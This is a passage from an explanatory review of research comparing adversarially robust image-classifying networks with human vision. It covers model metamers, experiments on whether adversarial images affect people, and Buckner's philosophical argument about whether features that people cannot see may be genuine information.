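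The 67.3% figure is probably lower than it would be on randomly chosen images, since images that two robust networks disagree on are likely to be difficult for a third. But people judged the same images, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap. The 17 networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so robust networks differ from each other about as much as they differ from people.

Among these 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree more with people. This is only weak evidence that robustness and human-like categories are unrelated, because the sample is small and includes only networks trained to be robust. Without standard networks for comparison, the experiment can't show whether adversarial training brings a network's categories closer to people's. The 2020 results on digits and CIFAR-10 suggest that it does, at least for simpler images.

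### Images with the same internal response

Another way to compare networks with people is to ask which changes each ignores. In colour vision, metamers are lights that look identical despite having different mixtures of wavelengths. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural image does. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognize the same object in both images.

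Metamers are images or sounds made to produce the same activity in a network as a natural image or sound. People typically couldn't recognize metamers made from the late layers of standard vision networks. The same was true for hearing networks, and the result held whether the networks had learned with or without labels.

Other networks generally failed to recognize these metamers too. How well they recognized the metamers from a given layer closely predicted how well people did. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, rather than shared by all networks and absent in people. Reznik and colleagues connect this with their own finding that each network did much worse on images aimed at it than on images aimed at other networks.

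When Ilyas and colleagues ran almost the same search to build their robustified dataset, people could usually see the intended class in the resulting images only if the network had been adversarially trained. Reznik and colleagues also cite the metamer study as evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to biological vision.

However, the improvement is only partial. Salvatore and colleagues started from static and searched for images that a highly robust network would confidently classify. They could recognize three of the ten classes in the resulting images, which varied in far more directions than photographs do.

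### Whether people have adversarial examples

The comparison so far is based on the assumption that small perturbations don't change what people see. If they did, robust networks might be closer to human vision than their error rates suggest.

The best-known evidence that adversarial changes can affect people comes from *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs to fool networks and showed them to people with limited time to answer. The changes affected people's answers too, and one altered cat often passed for a dog. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported that subtle changes of this kind can also shift people's choices. People named the wrong class for Bartoldson and colleagues' 280 images even with unlimited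 time, but those photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to make out even before an attack.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that networks misclassify and asked which label a computer would give. Some were fooling images with no visible object, and others were ordinary pictures with a small patch of altered pixels, such as a daisy that a network classified as a jaguar. For most of the images, people picked the computer's label well above chance.

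*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that people and networks agreed only weakly on how to label adversarial images, and that agreement varied greatly between participants and between images. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses. If an image is mostly orange and only one available label names something orange, a person can choose that label without recognizing any object. When the researchers controlled which images and labels people saw, agreement fell almost to chance.

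This criticism applies more to Zhou and Firestone's experiments than to those with subtle changes to photographs. Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess what a computer would answer, and a person who correctly guesses "jaguar" may still plainly see a daisy. The experiments with subtle changes found a shift in people's own choices, which is better evidence that people and networks share a sensitivity. But the effect is much weaker than in standard networks, where an attack at 8/255 changes the answer for nearly every photograph.

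People may have weaknesses that no experiment has found. To attack a network, researchers use its gradients or at least query it thousands of times, and they can't do either with a person's visual system. Every attack on people so far has therefore relied on transfer from networks. Such attacks could miss many weaknesses, since Nakkiran's attack nearly always fooled its target but hardly ever fooled another network of the same design. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's (2015) suggestion that each person may have vulnerabilities of this kind. They accept that their comparison can't rule this out, because they aimed images at particular networks but not at particular people.

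Bartoldson and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2022), who found that neurons in the primate visual system are susceptible to adversarial attacks. Guo and colleagues suggest that the internal representations of adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as those neurons. However, a change in some neurons' activity does not necessarily change what the animal recognizes.

### Whether people are the right standard

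All these comparisons count a difference from people as an error by the network. Buckner (2020), a philosopher, questions that assumption in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. He starts from the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. If networks can learn to classify real photographs from patterns that people can't see, those patterns are not just noise in the training set, and a network that uses them may be detecting real information that people miss.

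Buckner compares the problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but each has also been "grue", a word Goodman defined to mean green before some future date and blue after it. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, yet everyone expects emeralds to stay green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive, and green is one of them. Buckner points out that this gives people a reason to trust the patterns they notice, but not to assume that the patterns they miss are useless. In problems such as predicting how proteins fold, the useful patterns may be ones nobody can grasp by looking.

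Some patterns that predict the label come from the process that produced the data, so Buckner doesn't conclude that networks are right to use every predictive pattern. A lens flare is a good sign that the camera was pointing towards a bright light, but there is no flare in the scene itself. When software rebuilds a signal from a limited number of frequencies, ripples appear next to sharp edges (the Gibbs phenomenon). They show where the edges are but are not part of the original signal. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of such artefacts before they can decide which of a network's invisible patterns to trust.

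He takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to people, but Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as non-robust if an attacker can reverse it with a limited change to the input. A thin line, for example, can be clearly visible and still be easy to erase. Some non-robust features may therefore be patterns that people could learn to use.

The argument is also weaker against Reznik and colleagues' results than against a general preference for human vision. "Lion" and "race car" are words for things that people recognize. If ten people agree that a computer-generated picture shows a lion, no other fact about the picture could prove them wrong and the network right.

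Whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on how an X-ray looks to anyone, so a faint pattern could be better evidence than anything a radiologist sees. Mouton and colleagues found useful non-robust features in medical images, but their tests on degraded images don't show whether the patterns came from the patients or from the equipment, because blur and noise would hide fine detail from either source. Scanning the same patients on two different machines would be a better test, since a pattern caused by the disease should appear in both sets of images.
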